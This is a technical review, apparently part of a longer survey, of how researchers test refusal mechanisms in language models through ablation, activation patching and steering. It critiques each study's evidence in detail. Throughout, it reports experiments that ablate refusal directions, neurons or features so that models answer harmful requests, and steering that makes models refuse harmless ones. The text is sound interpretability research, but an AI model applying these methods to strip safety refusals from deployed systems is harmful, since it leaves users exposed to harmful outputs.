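Li and colleagues describe these neurons as the dominant refusal pathway. That is a reasonable description of Qwen3-VL-2B, where refusal of direct requests fell from 93% to 6%. It is hard to accept for Qwen3.5-9B, which still refused 90% of them, down from 98%. (In that model, the neurons mainly affected stock phrases.)

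The remaining refusals could come from further backups. In Gemma-4-31B, the third round found 30 neurons, one more than the second, so the search was still finding neurons when it stopped. The refusals could also come from many neurons whose individual effects are too small to distinguish from the controls, or from parts the search didn't cover. The search ranked neurons by their activity at the last prompt token and evaluated them by the first word of the response, so it could miss a neuron that affects refusal in some other way.

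Some neurons found in later rounds may not be backups. Each round tested at most 500 of roughly 2,000 candidates, so the second round may have tested neurons that the first did not. Others may have narrowly missed the threshold in the first round. The share found after the first round, between 22% and 62%, is therefore an upper limit on the share that self-repair had hidden. Measuring the same neurons before and after disabling the first set, as Gong and colleagues did with heads, would show which effects had grown.

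### Redundant layers and features

Directions can also be redundant. The LessWrong replication on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first identified a "master" layer, the layer whose own refusal direction, when ablated, turned the most refusals into answers. It then compared three ablations on 100 harmful requests. It scored refusals by keywords and by a logit measure, where lower values mean less refusal.

| Ablation | Requests not refused | Logit measure of refusal |
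|---|---|---|
| Master layer's direction, removed at every layer | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction, removed at that layer | 97% | −0.98 |
| Each layer's own direction, except at the master layer | 98% | −0.96 |

Leaving the master layer out of the ablation made no difference on either measure. The post concludes that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary. The experiment shows that refusal can be ended without intervening at the master layer, but it is a weak test of redundancy. Anything the master layer adds along the refusal direction reaches the next layer, where the ablation is active again. If neighbouring layers have similar directions, that ablation removes most of what was added. The master layer's contribution could therefore have been essential to refusal but removed by the later ablations.

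It would be more informative to ablate the direction at one layer, at another, and at both, and compare all four outcomes, including the one with no ablation, as in the example with A and B. The counts in the table are too close to 100% to distinguish the methods. By the logit measure, removing the master layer's direction everywhere pushed the model further from refusing than removing each layer's own direction did.

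Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found more direct signs of self-repair in refusal itself. They studied sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they collected the features most closely aligned with the refusal direction, then discarded those with little effect on the probability that the response would begin with "I". Ablating the remaining features produced harmful answers to 70% of the prompts in Llama and 33% in Gemma. Ablating equal numbers of random active features produced harmful answers to no prompts in Llama and five prompts in Gemma.

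In Llama, 77 of the 110 selected features were inactive on prompts for which the search had picked them, as were 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma. Setting an inactive feature to zero does nothing by itself. But when Prakash and colleagues left these features out of the ablation, it succeeded on only 372 prompts in Llama instead of about 600, and on 103 in Gemma instead of about 280. They infer that removing the active features turns on some of the inactive ones, which then help to restore refusal.

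To check, they ablated only the active features and recorded the silent ones. In Llama, 74% of the silent features became active, about 97% of the time on the special token that marks the beginning of the text. A token's activity in these models can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the harmful request cannot affect the first position, and the features were reacting to the ablation there. Later tokens can still draw on the first one, so the features may influence refusal anyway, but their behaviour looks more like a side effect of the intervention than a backup mechanism for refusal.

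When Prakash and colleagues set these silent features to high values on harmless requests, Gemma described meditation as harmful and, at higher values, refused to discuss it. Llama produced only garbled text containing the word "no". The evidence that the features are related to refusal is therefore stronger for Gemma. The identity of individual features is uncertain in both models, because autoencoders trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features, according to work that Prakash and colleagues cite.

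They also looked for features that interact with the first set. In Llama, ablating only these additional features produced harmful answers to 330 of the 372 prompts. It also switched off an average of 12% of the active features in the first set and reduced the activity of the rest by 81%. Since ablating the second set alone was usually enough to stop refusal, the two sets evidently work more like consecutive steps, both needed for refusal, than like backups for each other. In Gemma, ablating the additional features produced harmful answers to only eight prompts.

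### What null and positive results show

If a model still refuses after a component is ablated, this shows only that the rest of the model can produce refusal on the tested prompts when the component is set to the chosen replacement value. The component may be irrelevant, but there are other possible explanations. Another component may do the same job in parallel, later components may have compensated for the loss, or other components may normally cancel the component's effect. The score may also be too coarse to detect a partial effect.

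Li and colleagues' search for neurons that respond to harmful images shows how much a null result depends on the test. They paired each image with the same neutral question and found between zero and nine neurons per model. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking had none, but it had refused only 5.7% of these prompts to begin with, so there was little refusal to trace. Gemma-4-31B also had none, although it gave stock refusals to more than 90% of the prompts. The Gemma result is better evidence that no single neuron has a large effect, but a group of interchangeable neurons could produce the same result. Li and colleagues describe refusal of harmful images as diffuse, but limit this description to the interventions they tested.

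A drop in refusal after a component is removed is stronger evidence than no drop, because it shows that the rest of the model did not fully compensate for the loss on those prompts. It doesn't show that the component produces refusal by itself, since removing any essential part of an AND gate or a chain has the same effect. The size of the drop is also an unreliable measure of how much the component normally contributes, because self-repair can reduce it and damage to other functions can increase it.

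Removing several components together does not show which of them refusal depends on. In the example with A and B, ablating an irrelevant component C along with them would still end refusal, and all three would seem to be involved. Restoring them one at a time would show the difference, because A and B would each bring refusal back and C would not. Li and colleagues tested every neuron separately for its effect on the opening words, but they measured the drop in judged refusal only for the full sets of 48 to 130 neurons, so it is still unknown how many of those neurons the drop depends on.

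## Copying activity from another run

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from another run of the same model, whereas ablation often sets it to zero or an average. The inserted value is therefore one the model produces, although it may not fit with the rest of the run.

### Record, replace, measure

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs using two prompts, a source and a base. The prompts might differ in one word, with one asking how to make a bomb and the other how to make a cake. In the first run, the researcher gives the model the source prompt and records the component's activity. In the second, the model receives the base prompt without any intervention. In the third, the model receives the base prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the component's activity with the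 recorded values, and all later parts of the model recompute.

The effect is the share of the gap between the two unpatched runs that the patch closes:

E = (patched − base) / (source − base)

An E of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and an E of 1 means it gave the base run the same score as the source run. For refusal, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* defines the score as the logit of the most likely refusal token minus the logit of the most likely compliance token. For example, the score might be 6 on the harmful request and −4 on the harmless one.

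| Copy | Source | Base | Patched | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless activity into the harmful run | −4 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| Harmful activity into the harmless run | 6 | −4 | 2 | 0.60 |

In the first row, the patch closes a quarter of the gap, but the model still leans towards refusing, so a count of refusals would not show the effect. E can also be negative or greater than 1. It becomes unreliable when the two unpatched runs score almost the same, because dividing by a small gap magnifies any noise.

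### Two directions, two questions

Copying a component's activity from the harmless run into the harmful run tests whether the component is necessary for refusal, while copying it in the other direction tests whether the component is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two tests are not symmetric.

A component that works only together with another, as in an AND gate, shows why. Suppose heads A and B are active on the harmful request and inactive on the harmless one, and a later neuron, N, triggers refusal only when both heads are active. The table gives E for each copy.

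| Copied component | Harmless into harmful | Harmful into harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 1 | 0 |
| A and B together | 1 | 1 |
| N alone | 1 | 1 |

Head A is needed for refusal, but copying its activity alone is not enough, because B is still inactive in the harmless run. If two components are redundant, each is enough but not needed. N is enough by itself only because its recorded value already reflects what A and B did. A component that passes the test for being enough may therefore play no part in recognising harm.

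The result also depends on which harmless prompt is used. If B were also active on that prompt, copying A alone would cause refusal, and A would look sufficient.

Experiments on refusal have found larger effects sometimes in one direction of copying and sometimes in the other. *How Alignment Routes* swapped the activity of single heads between 120 matched pairs of sensitive and ordinary prompts, and measured how improbable the ordinary prompt's continuation was under the model. In Gemma-2-2B, the strongest candidate closed 8.45% of the gap when tested for need but only 1.34% when tested for sufficiency, which fits a component that depends on others. The corresponding figures were 1.13% and 0.34% in Qwen3-8B, and 3.37% and 3.31% in Phi-4-mini. The Qwen effect is tiny but unlikely to be noise, since none of 10,000 random reshufflings of the signs produced one as large.

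In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) ran a model on two prompts that differed only in a harmful word. They swapped the outputs of a group of "detection heads", which attend to that word, between the two runs. They then measured how much a separate group of "refusal heads" wrote along a refusal direction.

| Model | Harmless into harmful | Harmful into harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |
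| Llama-2-7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |

The harmful activity had the larger effect in every model. This would be expected if other components also pass information about harm to the refusal heads, since that information would still reach them in the harmful run after the detection heads' contribution was removed. Chu and colleagues conclude that the detection heads influence the refusal heads directly, and that the two groups do not merely respond to a common cause. The swap supports an influence, since nothing before the detection heads changed. But the patching results cover only the activity of other heads, not whether the model refused.

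An internal effect may leave the model's answer unchanged. When *How Alignment Routes* removed its strongest head in Phi-4-mini, the model still refused 30 of 30 requests. Removing 26 heads across several layers lowered the number of refusals to 18.

Copying the output of single heads has also done little to change the model's answers. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) copied one head's last-token output from a prompt that Llama-3.1-8B answered into one that it refused. No head reversed more than 3 of 49 mistaken refusals of harmless tasks, and none of the 15 heads reversed any of 10 refusals of harmful requests. A head that reverses 30% of such refusals on average could still reverse none of ten by chance. Maskey and colleagues read the results as a sign that refusal is distributed, but advise against treating them as precise estimates.

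### Twins that differ only in harm

Patching locates the parts of a model that handle whatever differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Copying activity from a run on "The Louvre is in" locates parts that deal with the landmark, while copying from an Italian version locates parts that deal with the language. Neither patch can locate parts that deal with what the two prompts share, such as being a statement about a place.

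For refusal, the ideal pair of prompts would differ only in harmfulness, but such pairs are hard to write. Changing "bomb" to "cake" also changes the topic, so copying the activity of a head that represents explosives would have an effect even if that head ignored every other type of harm. Keeping the topic and changing the purpose, for example by having a safety inspector ask the same question, usually adds words. The positions in the two prompts then no longer line up, and it is unclear which activity to copy where.

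The components a study finds can depend on which words the researchers change. Zhang and Nanda tested this on GPT-2-small with the sentences about Mary and John. When they changed the repeated name, patching identified only one of the three heads known to copy the answer. When they changed the other two occurrences of the names, almost every version of patching identified all three.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend pairs with small differences for exploring a model and a wide range of pairs for confirming a hypothesis. For refusal, the range could include pairs of harmless requests that differ in a single word, such as "cake" and "kite". If copying a component's activity between these requests changes the refusal score as much as copying it between a "bomb" request and a "cake" request, the component is not responding specifically to harm.

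Some studies of other tasks add random noise to the important words instead of writing a twin. Zhang and Nanda advise against this where a twin is available, because noise can disrupt the model's normal workings. On the Mary and John sentences, the name-copying heads normally gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. With noise, they gave 26% to the correct name and 21% to the wrong one.

Even a good pair produces some results that are true by construction. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) copied whole residual-stream vectors from harmful runs into harmless ones, using 40 pairs. The two runs are identical before the word that differs, so copying there does nothing. Copying at that word in an early layer is almost the same as typing the harmful word into the prompt, so the model's refusal is expected.

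In Hu and colleagues' experiment, copying activity in the middle layers triggered refusal most often at the tokens immediately after the harmful word, and less often at the last position. They conclude that the model builds its refusal just after processing the harmful word. However, they replaced activity in three neighbouring layers at a time, which can exaggerate a peak. In Zhang and Nanda's tests on factual questions, replacing activity in three to ten layers together had a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects.

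### Scoring a patch when the outcome is a long answer

Most patching methods were developed for tasks where a single token, such as "Paris" or "Mary", determines the outcome. For refusal, a first-token score is only a proxy for the whole answer.

Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring a patch's effect with a difference between logits rather than a probability. A probability cannot fall below zero, so if a refusal opener is already very unlikely in the harmless run, a patch that pushes further against refusal will seem to have no effect. Probabilities also distort the size of positive effects. With the other logits held fixed, raising a refusal opener's logit by 2 increases its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 0.1% to only 0.7%.

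Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch that damages the model can look like a success when measured by logit difference. In the example above, the harmful run scores 6 and the harmless one −4. Suppose a patch breaks the model so that refusal and compliance openers become equally likely. The score falls to 0, so E is (0 − 6)/(−4 − 6) = 0.6, which looks like a strong effect. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the two logits separately, and for refusal it also helps to read the model's answers.

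Whether the opening words identify a refusal depends on the model. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Foo and Lee found that all 300 refusals began with "I'm", while none of the 180 compliant answers, including 60 that the model gave only because of an ablation, began with "I". In Qwen2.5-3B, Hu and colleagues found that some patches made the model assign a fairly high probability to "I'm sorry", but it wrote "I'm happy" and continued without refusing. They therefore generated answers and separately marked the places where a patch produced a full refusal.

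### Copying between an aligned and an unaligned model

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, copied activity between two versions of a model, one with safety training and one without, while both processed the same text. They avoided both the twin prompts and the single-token score. *Weight Patching* (2026) argues that copying between models with a fixed prompt locates where a behaviour takes effect during a run, which may differ from where the responsible weights are.

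The method requires a given neuron to mean the same thing in both models. Chen and colleagues therefore trained their own pairs of models from Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They taught each model to follow instructions, then trained a copy to prefer safe answers, using a technique that only rescales each neuron's activity. They ranked the neurons by how much their activity differed between the two versions while the models wrote answers.

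To test the top neurons, they ran the safety-trained model on the prompt and recorded those neurons' activity. They then ran the other model on the same prompt with the recorded activity inserted, and added the next token it predicted to the text. They repeated both runs after each new token, recording the activity afresh, until the answer was complete.

Chen and colleagues report that copying the activity of about 20,000 neurons (5.7% of those in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma) recovered more than 90% of the safety-trained model's performance. A separate model scored how unsafe each answer was. Applying the formula for E to the average scores gives the following results on four collections of harmful prompts.

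| Model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailBreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The 90% figure holds for Llama-2 and Mistral on BeaverTails, the collection used for the main test, but recovery is mostly between 67% and 87% elsewhere. For Gemma on BeaverTails, dividing the patched model's score by the safety-trained model's score gives 93%, but this ignores how safe the model was before the patch. Recovery measured from that starting point is 81%, which is still a large effect for a small share of the neurons.

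As a control, Chen and colleagues copied equal numbers of random neurons from the same layers and found no effect. But they had selected as the top neurons those whose activity differed most between the two models, so copying random neurons made a much smaller change. A stricter control would use neurons that some unrelated training had altered by a similar amount.

Chen and colleagues copied the activity of these neurons from the safer model into the less safe one, which tests whether the neurons are enough to make a model safer. They conclude that safety alignment relies on these neurons, which means the neurons are necessary. To test that, they would have to copy activity from the less safe model into the safer one and check whether it became unsafe.

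Harmless answers that are not refusals also raise the safety score, and part of the patch's effect may come from the text the model has already written. Once the patched model has written an apology, even a model without safety training is likely to continue with a refusal, so the neurons may matter mainly for the first few words. Stopping the patch after those words would test this.

### Replacing whole states in Qwen3.5-VL-27B

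*Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) uses pairs of prompts with the same harmful content, such as an ethnic stereotype, phrased as a statement in one prompt and as a question in the other. Qwen3.5-VL-27B refuses the statements more often. In seven of 128 scenes, it refused the statement but not the question.

The researchers copied whole residual-stream vectors from the question's run into the statement's run, at one of five neighbouring late layers, and checked whether the model still refused. They then chose one layer and repeated the two more extreme replacements on seven new cases from another 128 scenes.

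| Positions replaced | Refusals removed, first set | Refusals removed, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation mark only | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Final position only | 4 of 7 (5 of 7 at one layer) | not reported |
| All 22, from the punctuation mark to the end | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

The result for all 22 positions is close to guaranteed. In Xu and colleagues' example, the statement and the question differ only in the punctuation mark, so the two runs can differ only at these 22 positions. Replacing all of them at one layer makes the computation on the prompt in later layers the same as for the question, so the answer must begin with the same word. Later words could differ slightly because they also draw on lower layers, which still hold the original statement. If the other pairs are similar, the 7 of 7 result confirms that the procedure works but is little evidence of where refusal is decided.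 This would also explain why all five layers gave the same result.

The smaller replacements are more informative. The punctuation mark is the only token that differs in the example, yet replacing its state removed no refusals. The information had evidently moved to other positions by these late layers. Replacing the state at the final position removed the refusal in four or five cases, so in the others the model must have used information from the positions in between to keep refusing.

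Seven cases can support only some of these comparisons. If they were a random sample of such cases, the 95% interval for the underlying success rate would be 59–100% for all 22 positions, 18–90% for the final position (counting four successes), and 0–41% for the punctuation mark. Adding the second set narrows the first interval to 77–100% and the last to 0–23%.

The contrast between all 22 positions and the punctuation mark is convincing even in the first set. All seven cases differ in the same direction, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Only three cases differ between all 22 positions and the final one, and chance would produce such a split 25% of the time.

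Xu and colleagues kept only requests for which rephrasing a statement as a question changed the outcome, about one scene in 18. These requests are borderline for this model, so the results may not apply to requests that it refuses however they are phrased. No confidence interval corrects for this selection, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their sets are small and selected.

They also tested the opposite direction on 13 other cases, using a third version of each prompt that restored the endorsement the question had removed but still did not make the model refuse. Copying the statement's states into this version at the last 21 positions made the model refuse in 12 of the 13 cases, which is again mostly what copying whole states should do.

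In a more selective test, Xu and colleagues split the difference between the two sets of states into a part along the change from statement to question and a remainder. Adding the first part alone restored refusal in 11 cases, while the remainder and random changes of matched size restored it in none. But when they added the first part to the plain question, which started further from refusal, it restored refusal in none of the 13 cases. Like head A in the earlier example, the first part was enough only when the run already contained some of what refusal required.

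## Amplification

Amplification is the reverse of ablation. Researchers increase a component's activity in a run where the model would normally answer, rather than removing the component from a run where the model refuses. If amplification makes the model refuse, later parts of the model can evidently turn that component's activity into a refusal.

### The push and its natural scale

For a direction r of length one, the operation is

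x' = x + αr

where α is the strength of the push. A negative α pushes away from refusal. Projection gives every prompt the same coordinate along r, but addition shifts all prompts by the same amount and keeps the differences between them.

In the earlier two-number example, the harmful and harmless averages lay 5 apart along r = (0.6, 0.8). With α = 5, the harmless prompts move from (1, 2) and (3, 0) to (4, 6) and (6, 4), the same positions as the harmful prompts. With α = 20, they move to (13, 18) and (15, 16), about three times as far along r as any real prompt. A refusal at α = 5 shows how the model treats activity that it produces on its own, but at α = 20 the model may be reacting to activity that it never produces on its own.

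Testing one strength gives only one point on a dose-response curve. If r carries the signal for refusal, the tendency to refuse should rise gradually with α, much of the rise should come by the time α reaches the natural gap between harmful and harmless prompts, and the responses should stay coherent. The number of refusals can still jump, because each prompt switches to refusal at some threshold, so it helps to plot a first-token score as well.

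*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a curve of roughly this shape for a different behaviour. It measured how often a model derailed, for example by replying to a task with several clarifying questions. At α = −12, −6, −3, 0, 3, 6 and 12, the model derailed on 0%, 4%, 16%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 86% of 50 test items, and the text stayed fluent at both extremes. The typical length of the residual stream at that layer was 12.1, so the largest added vectors were about as long as the residual stream vector itself. Additions of that size may be well beyond the natural variation along the direction.

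### Refusing harmless requests

Arditi and colleagues added the raw difference in means, so α equalled the natural gap. They added it at every token position, but only in the layer the direction came from. Models that normally answered everyday Alpaca instructions then refused them. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B produced a refusal stating that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

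The strength is natural only at the token where it was measured, which comes after the request. Activity at earlier tokens, such as "yoga", may never vary that much along r. The experiment also used only one strength per model, so it doesn't show how the effect changes with strength.

The size of the effect varied widely between models. On the validation prompts, the average log-odds of a refusal opener after addition ranged from 1.1 (odds of 3 to 1) to 1.9 in the four Qwen models, but reached 7.7 (more than 2,000 to 1) in Llama-3 8B. Some of this variation may come from the selection procedure, which ranked candidates by the effect of ablating them and could pass over ones that induced refusal more strongly.

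The LessWrong replication also added the raw difference. This led to refusals for 99 of 100 harmless requests, and the responses stayed coherent. But when the replication scaled the direction to length one and multiplied it by 20, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct repeated the word "prohibited" for the whole response, whatever the request. The intervention had clearly affected something connected with refusal, but the output was no longer a refusal in any useful sense.

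Wang and colleagues guard against this by scoring coherence and refusal together:

S = (1/n) Σ M_i × Q_i

Here M_i is 1 if response i is a refusal and Q_i is 1 if it is coherent, so a response that only repeats "prohibited" scores zero. On this score, adding one direction worked almost as well as adding up to five in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. However, the layer and strength were the best combination from a range tried on validation prompts. The result is therefore the largest effect found in that search, and producing it may require a larger shift along the added directions than any real prompt causes.

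### Why some models respond less

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, compared three models using a different kind of direction. They disabled a small set of attention heads involved in refusal and recorded how the model's activity changed on harmful and on harmless prompts. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of change apart and used its weights, w, as the direction. The strength was not fixed:

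α = (logit(p) − (w·x + b)) / ‖w‖²

Here x is the current activity relative to a reference run, b is the classifier's offset, and p is the probability of refusal that the classifier should output after αw is added. The push shrinks towards zero as the activity approaches the level that gives p. Before the push, none of the models refused any harmless prompts. The table gives refusal rates after the push, on 100 prompts from each of two collections.

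| Model | Alpaca | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B | 42% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18% | 28% |

Wu and colleagues call the direction a functional switch for refusal. That description fits Llama on the Alpaca prompts, but hardly fits Mistral on the Guanaco prompts. They attribute Qwen's weak response to a safety mechanism that is distributed and hard to steer along a line. Alternatively, the classifier may have found a poor direction for Qwen, or its target may have been too easy to reach. The formula equalises the classifier's output across models, but not the effect on later layers.

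Another experiment by Wu and colleagues favours this second explanation. They built a separate direction for recognising harm and added it while the models answered 100 ambiguous prompts, such as a question about how to silence someone. They report how often each model then read the prompt as malicious and how often it refused in those cases. Multiplying the two gives refusal rates of about 90% for Qwen, 69% for Mistral and 4% for Llama, the reverse of the order in the table. Ambiguous prompts are easier to misread than ordinary ones, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. Still, adding a single direction can evidently make Qwen refuse, so a low refusal rate after amplification may only mean that the researchers amplified the wrong direction.

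### Random pushes of the same length

The usual control for amplification is a random direction with the same α. Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* used this control for refusals caused by a lack of knowledge, such as declining to answer a question about a film released after the model's training data ends. Such refusals may work differently from refusals of harmful requests.

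Kazei steered Gemma 2 2B's activations along a candidate direction on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. Adding a vector 0.31 times as long as the residual stream vector turned 30% of the wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 7% for two random directions. At 0.92 times, the candidate direction reached 40%, but one random direction reached 20%. That difference is six questions out of 30, which could easily be chance.

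Two random directions are also too few. If the real direction were no better than a random one, it would still beat both a third of the time. It would have to beat 19 random directions to bring that chance down to one in twenty.

Very large pushes produced results that amplified refusal can't explain. In an earlier run on Gemma, a push six times as long as the residual stream turned 87% of wrong answers into refusals, but a push 25 times as long turned only 57%. Pushing six lengths away from refusal also produced refusals in 40% of cases, and the responses started with garbled foreign words. In Llama 3.2 3B, pushes of almost eight lengths produced refusals on 75% of 12 questions when directed towards refusal and 83% when directed away from it. Pushing in both directions is therefore a simple check. If refusals rise both ways, the size of the push is probably responsible.

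Models also differ in how they react to random pushes. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) pushed models from Chinese to English and found that some larger Qwen models also drifted substantially towards English when pushed in random directions. It recommends comparing a direction's effect with that of random pushes in the same model, instead of assuming that random pushes do nothing. A heavily safety-trained model might similarly default to refusing when pushed in a random direction.

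There is little direct evidence on whether random pushes cause safety refusals. Khindkar and Povarova's random features caused none in 150 trials on Gemma-2-9B-IT. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports modest gains from random directions on JailbreakBench, but these are gains in task accuracy, not counts of extra refusals.

### Vectors meant for other behaviours

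A direction can outperform every random control and still not be specific to refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) added vectors that researchers use to change other traits, such as sycophancy or openness, to six models at up to 1.5 times the vectors' original length. Each vector is the average difference in activity between two answers to a multiple-choice question, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't.

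Many of the vectors changed refusal. In the Qwen models, a vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights sharply increased refusal of harmless prompts, while one for a model's awareness that it is a text model reduced it. If researchers had found the first vector while searching for a refusal component, its effect on harmless prompts would have looked like good evidence that it implements refusal.

The obvious explanation is that these vectors overlap with the refusal direction. In five of the six models, a vector's cosine similarity with that direction correlated strongly (−0.92 to −0.95) with its effect on how often the model gave harmful answers to prompts with a simple jailbreak added. The sixth model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no clear relationship.

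The overlap seems to cause only a small part of the effect. Li, Fastowski and colleagues used projection to remove each vector's component along r before adding the vector to the model. This reduced the average effect on harmful answers by only about 15% to 25% in the same five models. They suggest that the vectors also overlap with other directions involved in refusal, or that later layers recreate activity along r from the rest of the vector. The cosine may also be a marker for some other property that the vectors share.

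Random directions are too weak a control for amplification, as they are for ablation. A stricter test would compare the refusal direction with vectors fitted to unrelated behaviours and scaled to the same length. Foo and Lee used a similar control for ablation, with directions fitted between benign prompts. If several of the unrelated vectors raised refusal just as much, the effect would be little evidence that the proposed direction has a particular role in refusal.

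### Responding to a signal and relying on it

Even a specific, graded and coherent effect shows only that later parts of the model refuse when they receive the signal. It does not show that the signal causes refusal in ordinary runs, where the component may not produce it.

Amplification can help identify which later parts of the model respond to a signal. Wu and colleagues added their harm-recognition direction while the refusal-related heads were disabled. The model never refused at any strength, although its output became more toxic as the strength increased. The refusal response evidently depends on those heads, but we can't tell from this what normally activates them.

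The usual reply is that removing refusal directions stops refusals, as in the ablation experiment of Arditi and colleagues, and adding them causes refusals. Together, these results are stronger evidence than either alone. A normally inactive direction would fail the removal test even if later layers respond to it, since there would be nothing to remove.

Passing both tests doesn't prove that a component carries the signal. Suppose a model refuses whenever a + b is above 5, where a is 4 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, and b is always 2.

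| Change to b | a + b on a harmful request | a + b on a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6, refuses | 2, answers |
| Set to 0 | 4, answers | 0, answers |
| Raised to 6 | 10, refuses | 6, refuses |
| Copied from the other request | 6, refuses | 2, answers |

Removing b ends refusal and amplifying it causes refusal, but b contains no information about the request. Only a determines which requests the model refuses. Copying b from one request to the other shows this, because b has the same value in both and the copy has no effect. A difference in means would not find b, but a search that ranks components by the effect of removing them could.

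Kazei's results for Qwen3-1.7B allow a test on a real model, which again concerns refusals for lack of knowledge. Kazei pushed the activity once, at the last token of the prompt, on 30 questions the model had answered wrongly and 30 it had refused.

| Push, relative to the length of the residual stream | Wrong answers that now begin like a refusal | Wrong answers that become refusals | Refusals that remain refusals |
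|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0% | 10% | 17% |
| −0.3 | 3% | 0% | 40% |
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| +0.3 | 50% | 13% | 100% |
| +0.9 | 97% | 30% | 100% |
| +1.8 | 100% | 30% | 100% |

The direction passes both tests, and general damage doesn't explain the results. At −0.3, random directions left at least 29 of the 30 refusals in place. At values up to +0.9, they turned no more than 13% of wrong answers into refusals.

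The two effects differ greatly in size. Kazei's figures imply that, before any push, refused questions lay further along the direction than wrongly answered ones by about 0.26 times the length of the residual stream, so a push of 0.3 is close to this gap. At that strength, pushing away from refusal ended 60% of refusals, but pushing towards it produced refusals for only 13% of the wrongly answered questions. That rate levelled off at 30%, even with pushes several times larger than the gap. We would expect this if refusing requires both the signal along this direction and something else that the wrongly answered questions lack.

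The push may have done little more than change the first word of the response. Most of the altered responses began with "As", and many continued with something like "As of 2024, the film was directed by" and a wrong name. When Kazei left the model's activity alone and forced the response to begin with "As", 37% of the wrong answers became refusals. Forcing "No" gave 27%. These rates are similar to the 30% from the push, although 30 questions are too few to show that they are equal. Safety refusals usually begin with something like "I cannot", which is harder to follow with an answer. Forcing those words on harmless requests would show whether they alone were enough to produce the refusal to discuss yoga.

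The two tests also gave different results in Wang and colleagues' experiments with instructed refusals. Adding the safety direction made their models refuse harmless requests, but removing it did not reliably stop the refusals that instructions had induced. The models can therefore refuse a harmless request without relying on this direction, even though adding it is enough to make them refuse.

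## Directions found by optimisation

Most of the refusal directions so far came from recorded activations, usually as a difference in means. Researchers can also train a direction to have the effect they want. They start with a random vector, intervene with it, and measure how far the model's output is from the desired one. They then adjust the vector in the way that reduces this error fastest, and repeat this over many prompts without changing the model's weights.

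A direction's ability to stop refusals is weaker evidence of how the model refuses when the direction was found by training. Arditi and colleagues picked the best of a hundred or more candidates, while training searches every direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. If some direction can stop refusals, training will probably find it, whether or not the model uses that direction in ordinary runs. Testing on new prompts shows that the effect generalises, but it can't show that the model normally refuses that way.

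### Three training aims

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained refusal directions for Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with three aims. Ablating the direction should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it at one layer should make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it should leave responses to harmless requests unchanged.

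The first two aims need example responses for the model to match. Wollschläger and colleagues generated these with the difference-in-means direction, ablating it to get answers and adding it to get refusals, so they trained the new directions to reproduce its effects. They acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may keep their directions from capturing fully distinct mechanisms.

On new harmful requests, ablating the trained directions worked about as well as ablating the difference in means, and adding them to harmless requests caused refusal more often. Ablating the trained directions also had smaller side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it lowered seven models' scores by between 1.8 and 4.4 points, compared with 3.0 to 8.3 for the difference in means. So some of the damage from ablating a difference in means comes from the choice of direction rather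 than from removing refusal itself.

### Cones

The same researchers then trained sets of perpendicular directions b₁ to b_N for which every mixture with non-negative weights should also work:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0

These mixtures form a cone, which in three dimensions looks like the corner of a box. The researchers ablated 256 random directions from each trained cone and found cones of up to five dimensions that affect refusal in every model they tested. The weakest directions became less effective as the cone gained dimensions, especially in smaller models, and in Gemma-2-2B performance dropped markedly beyond four dimensions.

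A cone can exist even if the model uses only one quantity to decide. Suppose a model refuses whenever a + b is above 5, and its activity (a, b) is (4, 4) on harmful requests and (0, 0) on harmless ones. These two points are 5.66 apart. The table shows a + b after ablating various directions on a harmful request, and after adding them at a strength of 5.66 on a harmless one.

| Direction | Harmful request, direction ablated | Harmless request, direction added |
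|---|---|---|
| None | 8, refuses | 0, answers |
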